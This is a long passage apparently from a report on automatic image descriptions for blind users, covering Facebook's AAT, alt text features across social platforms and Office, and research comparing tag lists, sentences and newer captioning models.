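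Later complaints included more basic problems with getting around the site, which left better photo descriptions of little help to the users affected. In *Making Meta Accessible*, the National Federation of the Blind pressed Meta to restore access for screen reader users on desktop and laptop computers. As a stopgap, Meta provided a web address that opened the mobile version of Facebook in a desktop browser.

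### The day sighted users saw the tags

On 3 July 2019, many sighted people discovered AAT by accident. Morris (2019) reported in *Instagram Is Down Again as Photos Won't Load for Some Users* that photos stopped loading on Instagram at about 8:45 a.m. Eastern time, and that Facebook and WhatsApp also had problems. Browsers can display alt text when an image fails to load, so users saw empty boxes with text such as "Image may contain: one or more people, selfie and closeup". Facebook blamed the outage on routine maintenance, according to Global News' *Here's why Facebook says user photos have 'automatic' descriptions*.

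The descriptions amused some people. Business Insider quoted Zack Whittaker, a TechCrunch editor, who thought "one person, beard" described him pretty accurately. BGR's *Facebook Uses AI To Analyze And Catalog Every Single Photo You Upload* quoted Ruben Salvadori, who joked "It's either me or Judas" after noticing that the software had left one person out of his picture.

Another description listed five smiling people indoors with "hoes". Business Insider wondered whether they had been holding gardening tools. More likely, the tag was "shoes" with its first letter missing, since "shoes" was in AAT's vocabulary and appeared in other people's screenshots.

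Others were alarmed to learn that Facebook analysed their photos at all. Some wondered whether it used the tags to target advertising. Facebook replied that the text was there for accessibility, Global News reported, but this didn't rule out other uses of the same analysis. The Verge's James Vincent, quoted in Business Insider, pointed out that once software can read something, it becomes easy to store and analyse. This worry was about Facebook's recognition engine, which processed every upload whether or not anyone needed a description.

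A third reaction was that the descriptions were poor. The GDELT Project's *Facebook's Image Outage Reminds Us How Bad Social Media Accessibility Really Is* (2019) argued that the outage had shown the general public how badly social media served disabled people. Hanley and colleagues also report a flurry of tweets about how vague the tags were. But the two tweets they cite complain that the text was "creepy" and don't mention vagueness, so these are better evidence of alarm than of dissatisfaction with quality.

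Not every sighted observer was critical. The technology journalist Dieter Bohn called AAT a "very nice!" accessibility feature in a tweet that Netimperative reproduced.

Morris, Global News and Business Insider did not quote any blind users. Screen reader users had already been hearing descriptions like these for three years. Sighted people could also compare the descriptions with the pictures. Salvadori could tell that someone was missing because he knew his own picture, whereas a blind friend would probably have accepted the count.

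### "Famously useless"

In January 2021, Chancey Fleet posted what became the best-known criticism of AAT, that Facebook's descriptions were "much loved by sighted journos but famously useless in the blind community", as Hanley and colleagues record. Fleet is blind and coordinates technology education at a braille and talking book library in New York. She was vice president of the National Federation of the Blind's New York affiliate when she gave the talk *Dark Patterns in Accessibility Tech*.

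Fleet was well placed to hear what blind people thought, but her social media post gave no figures. Hanley and colleagues, who quote her, describe the feedback from blind and low-vision people more cautiously as "mixed", largely because the descriptions had so little detail. Fleet posted in the month Facebook announced its rebuilt system, so she was mainly judging the first version.

The description "famously useless" is hard to reconcile with Raella's report that most blind users were excited in 2016. One explanation is that users lost their early goodwill. Commenters on AppleVis had tolerated descriptions like "ocean" and "food on a plate" because they expected rapid improvement, and King had told them that the launch version would seem like child's play within a few years. Two years later, Desai was still describing a vocabulary of just over 100 concepts.

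People also meant different things by "useful". Facebook's survey asked whether photos had become easier to make out, and for many people they had. Raella wanted to say something sensible about a friend's photo, and "one person smiling" is rarely enough for that. Fleet objected partly because automatic alt text often lacks the "emotional valence" of a human description, as she says in the 2022 article that kestrell reposted. She had used the same word in 2020 about an art exhibition of AAT's descriptions of famous photographs.

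In her 2019 talk, Fleet blamed many accessibility failures on companies that design for blind people without consulting or employing them. That can't fully explain AAT's shortcomings, because King helped lead the project and Facebook interviewed blind users, tested prototypes with them and ran a large trial. But the trial tested whether AAT was better than hearing "photo", and a feature can be better than that and still leave people with very little to say about a picture.

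Even the American Foundation for the Blind, which had honoured Facebook, later published similar criticism. In the foundation's *Beyond Alt Text* (2025), Alex Katsarakes, a digital accessibility resident there, discusses a typical tag list: "Image may contain: outdoor, dog, person, grass." Katsarakes calls it "Technically true, maybe" but almost useless in practice. The article accepts that a vague description can be better than silence, but warns that "better than nothing" is "a dangerously low bar". Facebook had set the same bar in its trial by comparing its tags with no description at all.

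## Who writes the description: platform, author or the reader's own software

Facebook's automatic alt text described photos without requiring anything of the poster, though the poster is usually the person who knows why a photo is worth sharing. Descriptions can also come from the poster, from a machine draft that the poster checks, or from software on the reader's own phone or computer.

The woman who posted the charity run photo can write that she and her sister have just finished a race, because she was there. The platform has the photo and could also use her caption and location. A reader's browser usually has only the photo. The four arrangements also differ in who is likely to notice a mistake.

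| Who produces the description | What triggers it | Information available | Who can correct it | Usual failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The platform | The poster leaves the alt text field empty | The photo, and possibly the post around it | The poster, if the platform allows it | The description is too general |
| The author, by hand | The author remembers the field | The photo and the reason for posting it | The author, sometimes only before posting | Nobody writes anything |
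| The author, with a machine draft | The app inserts a draft, or the author requests one | The photo, plus whatever the author adds | The author | The author accepts a weak draft |
| The reader's software | The reader reaches an undescribed image | Usually the photo alone | Nobody, in any lasting way | The author never learns of the error |

### Descriptions the platform adds

Instagram introduced automatic alt text on 28 November 2018, two and a half years after Facebook. Instagram (2018) said that object recognition software would produce a list of items a photo might contain, and that screen reader users would hear the list in the main feed, on the Explore page and on profiles. On the same day, it began letting people write alt text for their own photos.

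The automatic list is a fallback for when the person posting a photo leaves the alt text field empty. In 2026 the American Foundation for the Blind still told Instagram users that the app may generate a description in this case, and that text written by a person is typically more accurate and informative. Meta launched Threads, its text-based network, in July 2023 with the same kind of AI-generated descriptions.

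LinkedIn quietly added a field for writing alt text in February 2019, as Social Media Today reported, and Lireo's *How to Add Alternative Text to LinkedIn Images* dates the automatic version to late August of that year. The automatic version used an image recognition service from Microsoft, which owns LinkedIn. According to G3ict, an organisation that promotes accessible technology, the system ranked possible descriptions by confidence, and LinkedIn recruited people to score its performance.

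LinkedIn also told posters that it might generate alt text after they posted if they didn't add any, and that they could edit it at any time, according to a prompt reproduced by Ask Dave Taylor, a technology advice site. This is sensible in principle because someone who was there can fix the software's mistakes, but the poster has to return to a finished post and look for text that sighted people rarely see.

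It's unclear whether LinkedIn still generates alt text automatically. A 2026 version of Elgin Community College's *Alt Text and Captions on LinkedIn* says LinkedIn may do so for images posted from its mobile app, but a 2025 version of Missouri S&T's *LinkedIn posts* says it currently doesn't. The guides may be describing different versions of the app, or one of them may be wrong.

TikTok started later. Its *Celebrating Global Accessibility Awareness* (2025) announced in May 2025 that creators could now add alt text to photo posts and that the company was testing AI-generated alt text. Çıtak (2025), in *TikTok is implementing AI-generated ALT texts for better accesibility*, described the test as a rollout and reported that the AI text would appear only when creators had written none. TikTok doesn't seem to have announced a general release. In November 2026 the accessibility specialist Deacon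 (2026), in *Accessibility Capabilities of Social Media Platforms*, listed TikTok among the services that merely allow alt text.

TikTok also makes alt text unusually hard to check. Creators can add it only in the mobile app and edit it only within seven days of posting, according to Accessible Social's *Alt Text on TikTok*, and the app has no setting for viewing the alt text of a published post. If TikTok's software describes a photo wrongly, screen reader users will hear the mistake, but the creator's sighted friends can't catch it because they won't see the description.

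Deacon (2026), in *Social Media Accessibility*, warns that a platform may generate alt text and then block the author from editing it, but doesn't name one that does. A writer for the American Foundation for the Blind complains that Stories, posts that disappear after a day, don't accept alt text. The same writer considers automatic alt text usually inaccurate and sometimes more confusing than none, though this is one person's judgement rather than a measured error rate.

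### Descriptions written by hand

Twitter relied on users to describe their own images. It introduced a description field in March 2016, just before Facebook launched AAT, and X still takes this approach. X's *How to add image descriptions* tells posters to select a button on the image and type up to 1,000 characters. Its example describes a mug of espresso in 178 characters, including the light brown crema.

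In 2022 Twitter began putting an "ALT" badge on images with descriptions, according to Deacon. Anyone who selects the badge can read the description on screen, so sighted followers can notice a mistake and tell the author. The badge also shows sighted people that alt text exists. Twitter added an optional reminder for people about to post an image without a description. The reminder addresses forgetting, which was one of the main reasons users gave Gleason's team for leaving descriptions out.

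An author who hears about a mistake may still be unable to fix it. Veronica With Four Eyes' *How To Add Alt Text On Social Media* reports that X, Bluesky and Threads don't let users add or edit alt text after posting an image, whereas Instagram does. But Instagram limits alt text to 100 characters, too few for X's espresso description, while X and Threads allow 1,000 and Bluesky allows 2,000.

#### Did Twitter or X ever generate alt text?

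X probably does not write image descriptions for its users. Its help page, in a copy from June 2026, covers only descriptions that people write themselves. Stanford University's *X (formerly Twitter)* states that X, unlike other platforms, does not generate alt text automatically.

The main evidence that Twitter provided automatic alt text is a passing remark from 2025, when Katsarakes of the American Foundation for the Blind included Twitter in a list of services with the feature but did not explain when or how Twitter had provided it. The confusion may come from software made by other companies and researchers. For example, someone using the Twitter A11y browser extension would have heard machine-written descriptions on Twitter that Twitter hadn't produced.

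#### Does Bluesky require alt text?

Deacon writes that Bluesky has required alt text for every image post since 2025, but has probably mistaken an optional setting for a rule.

The Digital Seams count found alt text on a fifth of Bluesky's image posts in July 2025, so Bluesky was not requiring it from everyone that month. Bluesky could have introduced a rule later in the year, but Accessible Social lists it with Facebook, X and others as a platform that allows users to write descriptions. Deacon's timeline has at least one other error, since it dates the launch of Threads to 2024 instead of 2023.

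Mastodon, a network of independently run servers, also lets people describe their images by hand. Deacon includes it among the platforms that allow alt text without requiring it.

### Machine drafts for the author to check

Microsoft Office gives the author a machine-written description to revise. In principle this combines the speed of software with the author's knowledge of the picture.

When Mack, Cutrell and colleagues studied PowerPoint for *Designing Tools for High-Quality Alt Text Authoring* (2021), the program put its description in the alt text box before the author opened it. According to Microsoft's support site, what Office does now depends on the computer. On Copilot+ PCs, Windows computers with a powerful chip for running AI models, Word and PowerPoint generate alt text as soon as the author inserts an image. The model runs on the computer itself and works only in English. On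 other devices, the author has to request a description, and Office sends the image to a Microsoft model in the cloud.

In both cases, Office adds a disclaimer that the description may be inaccurate. Microsoft encourages authors to revise the text and lets them turn off automatic generation. It also advises against using the feature to identify people or interpret their emotions.

An author on a Copilot+ PC can insert a photo, never look at the alt text Office generates, and send the file to a colleague who uses a screen reader. The colleague hears a description nobody has checked, much as blind users do on Instagram. On other computers, Office produces a description only if someone asks for one, so whoever asked has probably at least glanced at it. But authors who forget to ask will leave their images undescribed.

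Microsoft drafts the alt text from the image alone, without using an organisation's other data. This is good for privacy, but it means the draft can't explain why a photo is in a presentation. Mack and colleagues interviewed six screen reader users, and three said that alt text must include the image's purpose. One of them repeatedly asked why the author had chosen a picture and how it was relevant to the text, which only the author can reliably answer.

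Some companies sell similar help to people who post on social media. Typefully's *Generate Image Descriptions with AI* (2025) announced a button for paying customers that drafts descriptions for all the images in a post. Metricool, a scheduling service, offers AI-generated alt text and supports alt text on Instagram, Facebook, Threads, Bluesky, Pinterest, LinkedIn and X. TheBlue.social's *Top 5 Tools for Generating Alt Text Automatically* promotes the company's generator, which is optimised for Bluesky and connected to a tool for cross-posting to Mastodon. The company advises users to check the results for errors.

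These tools make it hard to tell who wrote a description. X generates no alt text of its own, but a poster can paste a machine draft into X's alt text field, and the ALT badge looks the same as it would on a carefully written description. Counts of alt text have the same problem, so the Digital Seams figure for Bluesky could include text that software wrote and the poster never read.

### Descriptions made by the reader's software

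The reader's own software can describe an image when neither the author nor the platform has done so. Google added this feature to its Chrome browser in 2019, Apple added it to VoiceOver on newer iPhones in 2020, and Microsoft added it to Edge in 2022. Chrome sends undescribed images to Google's servers and Edge sends them to Microsoft's, while VoiceOver analyses them on the phone.

The reader's own software needs no cooperation from the poster or the website. A blind person can turn it on once and then get descriptions on X, on a local newspaper's site or in an online shop. They also don't have to ask a friend.

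The reader's own software can help only if it recognises that a description is missing. It can't help with a holiday photo that a web developer has wrongly marked as decorative, because the screen reader skips it. A browser that describes only images without alt text will also leave a poor description such as "Image may contain: outdoor" in place, even if its own model could produce something better.

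When a reader's browser writes the description, only that reader receives it. The photographer never sees it, and nobody can correct it for other readers. Two blind friends who use different browsers may hear different descriptions of the same picture and have no way to tell which is right.

An informal experiment shows both the strength and the weakness of these descriptions. For *AI-Generated Images from AI-Generated Alt Text*, Roselli (2022) gave Google's automatic descriptions to image generators, including Craiyon and Midjourney, to see what pictures they would produce. Google had matched one photo to its venue, which Roselli's own description hadn't named. Roselli credits this match for Craiyon's good results, although its pictures didn't show the same view as the original. Midjourney's pictures included one of a large room full of people with no art on the walls.

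So Google's software supplied a useful fact that a knowledgeable human author had left out. But its description was vague enough to fit scenes quite unlike the photo. An image generator fills in whatever a description leaves open, and a listener may do the same.

### What was available in 2026

Companies often change these features without an announcement, so the table gives the latest state for which there is good evidence.

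| Service | Who writes the description | Introduced | Latest known state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram | Poster, with the platform as a fallback | November 2018 | The app may describe a photo if the poster doesn't (2026) |
| Threads | Poster, with the platform as a fallback | July 2023 | Manual field available (2026); automatic descriptions at launch |
| LinkedIn | Poster, with the platform as a fallback | Manual February 2019, automatic August 2019 | Manual field available; guides disagree about automatic text |
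| TikTok | Poster | 2025 | Manual field on mobile; AI text in testing in May 2025, with no known general release |
| X | Poster | March 2016, ALT badge 2022 | Manual field only (2026) |
| Bluesky | Poster | Before July 2025 | Manual field, which users can make compulsory for themselves |
| Mastodon | Poster | 2017 | Manual field (2026) |
| Word and PowerPoint | Author, with a machine draft | Before 2021 in PowerPoint | Automatic on Copilot+ PCs, on request elsewhere |
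| Chrome | Reader's browser | 2019 | Optional at launch; Roselli tested Google's descriptions in 2022 |
| VoiceOver | Reader's screen reader | 2020 | Optional at launch, on newer iPhones |
| Edge | Reader's browser | 2022 | Optional at launch |

### How much authors change a machine draft

Machine-drafted alt text is much safer if authors check it. There seems to be no published figure for how often Office or social media users edit these drafts, but researchers have measured how often people edit machine drafts in other kinds of writing.

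Wikipedia tested machine-written short descriptions of articles in its Android app. According to *Integrating Machine-Generated Short Descriptions into the Wikipedia Android App* (2026), editors accepted 23.49% of the descriptions unchanged, accepted 14.49% with changes and rejected 62.02%. The true rejection rate was lower, because this figure includes suggestions that editors never opened. Of the descriptions they used, editors left about 62% unchanged.

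Researchers describing their own work were much more particular. In *Understanding How Paper Writers Use AI-Generated Captions in Figure Caption Writing* (2025), people wrote figure captions with AI suggestions available. Almost everyone used the suggestions in some way, and participants began typing without them in only three sessions. But only one participant kept an AI caption unchanged, and only for one figure.

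The difference makes sense because the researchers knew their figures well and wanted their papers to look good, while the Wikipedia editors were adding brief labels to articles they may not have written. Someone posting a holiday photo knows the picture just as well as the researchers knew their figures, but may care much less about the wording of text that most friends will never see.

A low rate of editing can reflect good drafts as well as careless editors. *How Do Novice Describers Edit AI Drafts?* (2026) studied beginners writing audio description, narration that tells blind people what is happening in a video. With the better of two kinds of AI draft, the beginners finished in less than half the time and made fewer major rewrites, partly because there was less to fix. But they could still miss subtle errors or stay too close to the draft's wording. To tell whether a lightly edited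 draft was good or its editor was inattentive, someone has to check the final description against the picture.

### Do drafts make alt text worse?

Mack and colleagues made that comparison for alt text in PowerPoint. They recruited 12 sighted Microsoft employees, half of whom had never added alt text in PowerPoint. Each person described images first in an empty box and then in a box that already contained PowerPoint's automatic text. The researchers rated the descriptions from 1 (irrelevant or inaccurate) to 4 (very complete).

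Across 24 pairs of descriptions, those written from scratch scored 2.96 on average, compared with 2.38 for those that began with a machine draft. Starting from the draft never improved the rating. The paper's test statistic is consistent with the draft lowering the rating in 10 pairs and making no difference in the other 14.

One photo showed a young person at a table with a cup of espresso. PowerPoint's draft description was "A person sitting on a table". One author, starting with an empty box, described the person's dark curly hair, glasses and espresso cup, and how she was leaning her head on her hand. When the same author started with the draft, they wrote "A young female person sitting on a table, smiling at the camera." This version left out most of those details and kept PowerPoint's mistake about where the person was sitting.

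The authors' comments help explain the drop in quality. One wrote only one sentence when the draft was that short, because there was "no expectation" of anything more. Another wrote more vaguely because the draft lacked detail. They seem to have treated the automatic text as an example of good alt text, although most of those who commented on its quality considered it between "usually unhelpful" and "totally wrong".

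One weakness of the experiment is that the empty box always came first, so the authors had already described the picture once before they saw the draft. Some may have been tired or unwilling to repeat themselves. The researchers could have controlled for this by giving half the authors the draft first. The sample was also small, and the researchers rated the descriptions themselves.

Even so, the authors were poor judges of whether a draft was good enough. Eight of the 11 who rated "a person sitting on a table" found it acceptable, but all the screen reader users rejected it. Another author accepted "A large crowd of people" for a festival where everyone wore red and white, despite mentioning the clothes when writing from scratch. An author who can see the picture may fill in the missing details without noticing that the text omits them.

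Eight of the 12 authors still preferred having a draft. One said it felt as if "somebody is helping me" and made them more inclined to put in the effort. That motivation matters because a mediocre description may be better than none. The study can't show how often a draft would lead people to write alt text they would otherwise skip, since everyone in it had agreed to write some.

For *How University Disability Services Professionals Write Image Descriptions for HCI Figures* (2026), Raees, Iwamoto and colleagues asked 12 staff members from university disability offices to describe figures from research papers on human-computer interaction. They wrote some descriptions alone and others with ChatGPT. Eleven experts in the field generally rated the AI-assisted descriptions higher. The staff also worked faster and felt more confident with ChatGPT.

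The two studies can be reconciled because they tested different situations. Participants in Mack's study were mostly describing pictures from their own slides, with a weak captioning system that often gave them less information about the image than they already had. The disability staff were describing complicated figures from an unfamiliar field, with a much more capable model. A draft is most useful when the software can supply something the writer lacks. Someone posting a family photo on Instagram already has nearly all the important information, so even a very good model may add little except fluent wording and a reminder to write something.

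Greater confidence also has a drawback. Raees and colleagues found that participants did little to question or steer ChatGPT's output, and they cite earlier research in which authors tended to trust AI-generated text too much and rarely edited it for accuracy. Experts on the subject rated the descriptions, but the study did not test whether blind readers understood the figures better.

Mack's team also tried helping authors write descriptions themselves. Two experimental versions of PowerPoint's alt text box listed what to include, such as the subject, the main action, the setting and what the audience should take away. Compared with the standard box, these prompts led to better descriptions for 12 images, equally good ones for nine and worse ones for three. A list like this prompts authors for information that software can't get from the picture.

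### Does automatic text stop people from writing their own?

Mack's experiment shows how a draft can affect someone who is already writing alt text. More worryingly, people may stop writing it because they expect the platform to do it for them.

Katsarakes of the American Foundation for the Blind calls this kind of problem "automated inclusion". Katsarakes argues that once software fills the gaps, companies may neglect their tools for manual descriptions, and may stop giving creators useful prompts or letting users report errors. The platform would then look accessible, and the company would no longer be under pressure to improve it. This is plausible, but Katsarakes offers no data showing that it has happened.

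Automatic text probably hasn't caused much of the shortage. Alt text was already very rare on Twitter in 2018, when the site had no automatic descriptions. *Barriers and Opportunities to Accessible Social Media Content Authoring* (2021) reviews earlier research in which people who wrote alt text did so mainly because they had a personal connection to someone with a disability or a general belief in inclusion. People with these motives are unlikely to think an automatic description such as "two people, smiling, outdoor" is good enough.

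Automatic alt text also can't discourage people from writing their own if they don't know it exists, and many Facebook and Instagram users learned about the tags only from the 2019 outage. The problem is more likely on LinkedIn, where a prompt told posters that the site might write alt text if they left the field empty. Some people may have taken this as permission to skip it, while others may have learned what alt text was from the prompt and decided to write some.

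Even if some people stop writing descriptions, the overall effect depends on how much a good description is worth compared with an automatic one. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 photos have good hand-written descriptions, and a platform introduces software that can describe 75% of the rest. If 10 of the 50 authors then stop writing, blind users lose 10 good descriptions and gain 720 automatic ones. They are worse off only if each lost description was worth more than 72 automatic ones.

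Automation seems clearly better if every photo counts equally. But the blind users in Gleason's study came across alt text far more often than the general rate would suggest, perhaps because they followed people who cared about accessibility. If those people stopped writing alt text, blind users would lose descriptions of the photos they were most likely to encounter and care about, even though the platform-wide average would barely change.

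There seems to be no published study of whether automatic alt text reduces manual alt text on a social platform. Instagram introduced both kinds on the same day, so its history can't settle the question. LinkedIn offered only the manual field for about six months in 2019, so it could compare how many people used the field before and after automatic text arrived. TikTok could run a better test by telling a random half of its creators that software will describe their photos if they don't, then counting how many in each half write their own descriptions.

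## Tag lists compared with full sentences

Software can describe what it recognises in an image with a list of tags or a full sentence, whether it runs on a platform, in an author's app or in a reader's browser. For the photo from the charity run, Facebook's method gave "Image may contain: two people, smiling, sunglasses, sky, tree, outdoor." A sentence captioning system might have produced "Two smiling women wearing sunglasses stand in front of a tree."

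The sentence is easier to picture because it says what the people are doing and where the tree is. But it also says that both women are wearing sunglasses, when only the sister was. The tag "sunglasses" doesn't contain this mistake because it doesn't say that anyone is wearing them.

Each tag has its own score, so designers can drop the tags that fall below a threshold and keep the rest. The claims in a sentence depend on each other, so "a person is walking a dog" is right only if the software is right about the person, the dog and the walking. Suppose it is right about the person 95% of the time, the dog 90% of the time and, when it has both right, the walking 80% of the time. If the first two are independent, the whole sentence is right about 68% of the time, while the tags "person, dog" are both right about 86% of the time.

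A sentence also emphasizes some things more than others. "A dog stands behind a man" is true of the charity run photo, but a listener would think the photo was about the dog. The order of a tag list can mislead too, though listeners probably infer less from it.

### Facebook's reasons for keeping a list

In 2016 Facebook chose tags because it thought sentence-writing models were too inaccurate for its users' photos. By January 2021 those models had improved a great deal, and Facebook now defended its short lists as "not poetic" but "highly functional", because they were quick to understand and easy to translate. Translating a list takes little more than one entry per concept in each language, while translating a sentence also requires the right word order and grammatical endings.

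Screen reader users had also told Facebook, when asked, that they wanted more detail about photos from friends and family and less about other photos. Facebook therefore kept the default description short and put the extra detail in an optional panel, which also ranked the things in a photo as "primary", "secondary" or "minor". It avoided the word "big" because listeners couldn't tell whether an object was large or, like a Chihuahua in a close-up, just took up much of the frame.

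MacLeod, Bennett and colleagues (2017) report in *Understanding Blind People's Experiences with Computer-Generated Captions of Social Media Images* that Facebook's own research had found that blind people preferred complete sentences to lists of keywords. They interpret Facebook's use of a list as a decision to put accuracy ahead of that preference. They don't say how strong the preference was, and preferring sentences doesn't mean that people can tell whether a sentence is true.

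Blind people also wanted information that is hard to put in a list. For *The Effect of Computer-Generated Descriptions on Photo-Sharing Experiences* (2017), Zhao, Wu and colleagues interviewed 12 visually impaired people about sharing their own photos. One, Gabi, looked for amusing pictures of her dog and didn't want to post one of him just eating. With a tag list, every picture in her album might be labeled "dog".

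Zhao's team then added automatic descriptions to six people's photo albums for a week. The descriptions helped the participants remember and organise their photos, but they wanted the extra detail of a sentence, such as what people and animals were doing and what objects were like. They also demanded more accuracy than people browsing other people's photos, because they had more to lose from a mistake, and they still asked a sighted person before posting.

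### How CaptionBot wrote a sentence

Microsoft chose sentences. Its public tool CaptionBot used a system that Tran, He and colleagues (2016) describe in *Rich Image Captioning in the Wild*. It worked in five steps:

1. A convolutional network scored the photo for visual concepts. One part of it covered 700 concepts and another covered 1,500 objects.
2. A language model combined the detected words into many candidate sentences.
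3. Two more networks turned the photo and each candidate into lists of 1,000 numbers. Training had taught them to give a photo and its caption similar numbers, so the system could rank candidates by how well they matched the photo. It also considered their length, their fluency and how many of the detected words they used.
4. Separate models looked for celebrities and about 5,000 landmarks.
5. A final model estimated how good the winning sentence was, having learned from 2,500 captions that people had rated. If the score was below 0.25, the system replaced the sentence with a template such as "this image is about" and the top concept.

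CaptionBot began with something like a tag list and built a sentence from it. Its language model had learned from COCO, a large collection of photos with captions written by people. A model trained this way learns which words usually go together, so it can describe a typical scene instead of the one in the photo.

Three crowd workers looked at each photo and rated its caption excellent, good, bad or embarrassing. A "good" caption had no errors and included some of the important details, while a "bad" one had errors or missed the gist. Without the fallback in step 5, 73.4% of captions for COCO photos were good or excellent, compared with only 31.5% for 1,380 photos from Instagram.

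On the Instagram photos, replacing doubtful sentences with a fallback, often just a tag in a template, raised the share of captions counted as good from 31.5% to 47.9%. Recognising celebrities and landmarks raised it to 49.5%, so the fallback accounted for 16.4 of the 18 points gained. A caption like "this image is about a dog" could count as good because it had no errors and mentioned something important.

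About half of the Instagram captions were still bad or embarrassing. The fallback missed many of these because bad captions had an average confidence score of 0.26, just above the cut-off. The fallback also had to accept or reject a whole sentence, so it couldn't remove a wrong verb and keep the correct nouns.

### The model that "beat" people in 2020

Models that wrote full sentences could describe only things they had learned to name, and most were trained on captioned photos, which are expensive to produce. Microsoft's *VIVO* (Hu, Yin and colleagues, 2020) used tags to expand their vocabulary. It first trained a model on 1.7 million images with about 6,400 kinds of tags. The researchers hid some of an image's tags, and the model had to predict them from the image and the remaining tags. Tags have no natural order, so if "dog" and "cat" were both hidden, the model could predict them in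 either order.

The researchers then trained the model to write sentences, using 118,000 COCO photos with five captions each. This let it combine sentence patterns from the captions with objects it had learned only from tags. For example, it could write "a person holding an accordion" even though none of its training captions mentioned an accordion.

In one of the paper's examples, a model without the tag training captioned a photo of a cello "a small orange vase with a handle on a table". The new model's caption was "a cello is on display in a glass case".

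Microsoft announced that its system's captions were "in many cases, more accurate than the descriptions people write". It based this claim on nocaps, a benchmark with nearly 400 kinds of objects that are rare or absent in COCO. Nocaps scored captions with CIDEr, which measures how closely a caption's wording matches captions people wrote for the same image, and SPICE, which compares the objects, properties and relationships the captions mention.

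| Test images | Score | Model | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | CIDEr | 86.6 | 85.3 |
| All | SPICE | 12.4 | 14.6 |
| Only those with unfamiliar objects | CIDEr | 80.1 | 91.6 |
| Only those with unfamiliar objects | SPICE | 11.1 | 14.2 |

The model did slightly better than people on wording and worse on content. On images of unfamiliar objects, which the benchmark was designed to test, people did better on both. These results make Microsoft's announcement hard to justify, although the model improved on earlier models.

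CIDEr is also a poor measure of what a blind listener needs. It scores a caption by its resemblance to captions other people wrote, so an important detail that nobody else mentioned adds nothing to the score. *CANVAS* (2026), a paper on describing art, cites research in which automatic scores were only weakly related to blind and low-vision people's preferences.

Microsoft said the new model was also twice as good on another benchmark as the model the company had used since 2015. For one photo, the old model's caption was "A man riding a skateboard up the side of a building" and the new model's was "A baseball player catching a ball". Microsoft added the new model to its vision service for developers and to Seeing AI, its app for blind people, and planned to add it to Word, Outlook and PowerPoint. ITPro reported that a later Microsoft model, VinVL, could detect 1,848 kinds of objects and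 524 attributes. VinVL beat the human CIDEr score by a wider margin than the earlier model had.

### Can a conversation repair a bad caption?

Before these improvements, *Toward Scalable Social Alt Text* (Salisbury, Kamar and Morris, 2017) tested how CaptionBot's sentences affected people's understanding. The study used 85 tweets with images and 235 crowd workers, who worked in pairs. One worker could see the image. The other, who was probably sighted but couldn't see it, stood in for a blind user.

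The second worker read the tweet, asked the first about the image and then wrote a description of it. Workers did this three times for each tweet, once starting with no caption, once with CaptionBot's caption and once with a version of that caption that another worker had corrected for five cents. This produced 255 conversations.

The researchers also tried replacing the conversation with written answers to eight standard questions, such as where the scene was and what the subjects were doing. Other workers then rated how helpful each caption or description would be to visually impaired people, from 1 to 5, both before and after seeing the image.

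| What the workers rated | Before seeing the image | After seeing it |
|---|---|---|
| CaptionBot's caption | 2.91 | 1.85 |
| Corrected caption | 3.63 | 3.74 |
| Description after a conversation with no starting caption | 3.70 | 3.65 |
| Description after a conversation that began with CaptionBot's caption | 3.92 | 3.64 |
| Description after a conversation that began with the corrected caption | 3.81 | 3.83 |
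| Description based on the eight answers | 3.42 | 4.10 |

People who couldn't see the images found CaptionBot's captions mediocre, and people who could see them found the captions poor. Before seeing the images, raters found the descriptions from conversations that began with these captions more helpful than any others. After they saw the images, their ratings of these descriptions fell significantly more than their ratings of descriptions from conversations that began with a corrected caption. Salisbury and colleagues conclude that flawed captions often mislead people so badly that a conversation can't fully correct the misunderstanding, and that no caption is often better than a wrong one.

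The second conclusion is weaker than it sounds. The bad captions made the final descriptions more deceptive, but not less helpful on average. After seeing the images, raters gave descriptions that started from CaptionBot's caption 3.64 for helpfulness, and those written from scratch 3.65.

The rules also made mistakes harder to fix. The sighted workers had to answer questions without describing the whole image, whereas a friend would probably just say the caption was wrong.

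The researchers repeated the exercise with seven blind or visually impaired adults, who each discussed three tweets with a researcher. These conversations also began with CaptionBot's captions, but the ratings barely fell when people saw the images, from 3.83 to 3.80. This may be because the researchers were better helpers than the crowd workers or the sample was so small. The damage to conversations is therefore less certain for blind people than for the sighted workers who stood in for them.

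The study compared sentences with other sentences, so it can't show whether a tag list would have worked better. But the workers' questions suggest what a list would have left out. Of 429 questions asked after reading a corrected caption, 15% were about where the photo was taken, 8% about what was happening, 7% about the pose of a person or thing, and 7% about what people were wearing or holding. Only 1% were about how many of something there were, although Facebook's list always began with the number of people. The corrected captions may have already given that information.

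Descriptions based on the eight standard questions had the highest final rating, 4.10, and were the only ones that seemed much better once people saw the image. Collecting three answers to each question cost $1.20 per tweet, compared with up to $0.95 for a conversation, but other blind users could reuse the answers.

### Why a wrong sentence is harder to doubt

Someone who hears only "Image may contain: indoor" for the photo of the cello would naturally ask what's in the picture. If the caption mentions an orange vase on a table, they already have an answer and are more likely to ask whether the vase has flowers in it. Salisbury and colleagues suspect that conversation often failed because people who trusted the first caption didn't know what to ask.

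The details in a sentence also make each other more believable. A vase may well have a handle and stand on a table, so nothing in the caption sounds odd. If the caption clashes with the post around it, listeners may still connect the two. MacLeod and colleagues observed blind Twitter users inventing explanations for captions that were completely wrong.

A false tag can also mislead people. "Vase" would be wrong in either format, but a tag list wouldn't add details such as a handle and a table. Leaving out the main subject of a photo can be worse than including a false tag, as when AAT described a photo of a dolphin only as "ocean". But a friend who hears "ocean" is less likely to leave an embarrassing comment than one who hears about a surfer who isn't there.

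### Paragraphs from newer models

Multimodal language models, which take images as well as text, can write whole paragraphs, so the choice between a tag list and one short sentence now seems dated. *Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors in a Decade of Vision-Language AI* (2026) found that these models made fewer errors of every type than earlier captioning models. Only one type, which the paper calls "spatial dependence", remained significant. It suggests that the models sometimes base their descriptions on different parts of an image than people do. A model with this problem could be right about everything it mentions and still leave out what a person would have noticed first.

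Descriptions can have fewer mistakes per claim and still be faulty just as often, because a paragraph makes many claims. *WanderGuide* (2025) tested a robot that guides blind people around unfamiliar buildings and describes what is there. The robot made some kind of error in 28.6% of its scene descriptions, and it often misread text, probably because the text was too far away. Its error rate was higher when it answered people's questions.

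Suppose a typical description made 12 independent claims. For 28.6% of descriptions to contain an error, each claim would have to be right about 97% of the time. At the 80% precision that Facebook required for a tag in 2016, all 12 claims would be right in only 7% of descriptions. Newer models than the robot's probably do better, but the chance of an error still rises with the number of claims in a description.

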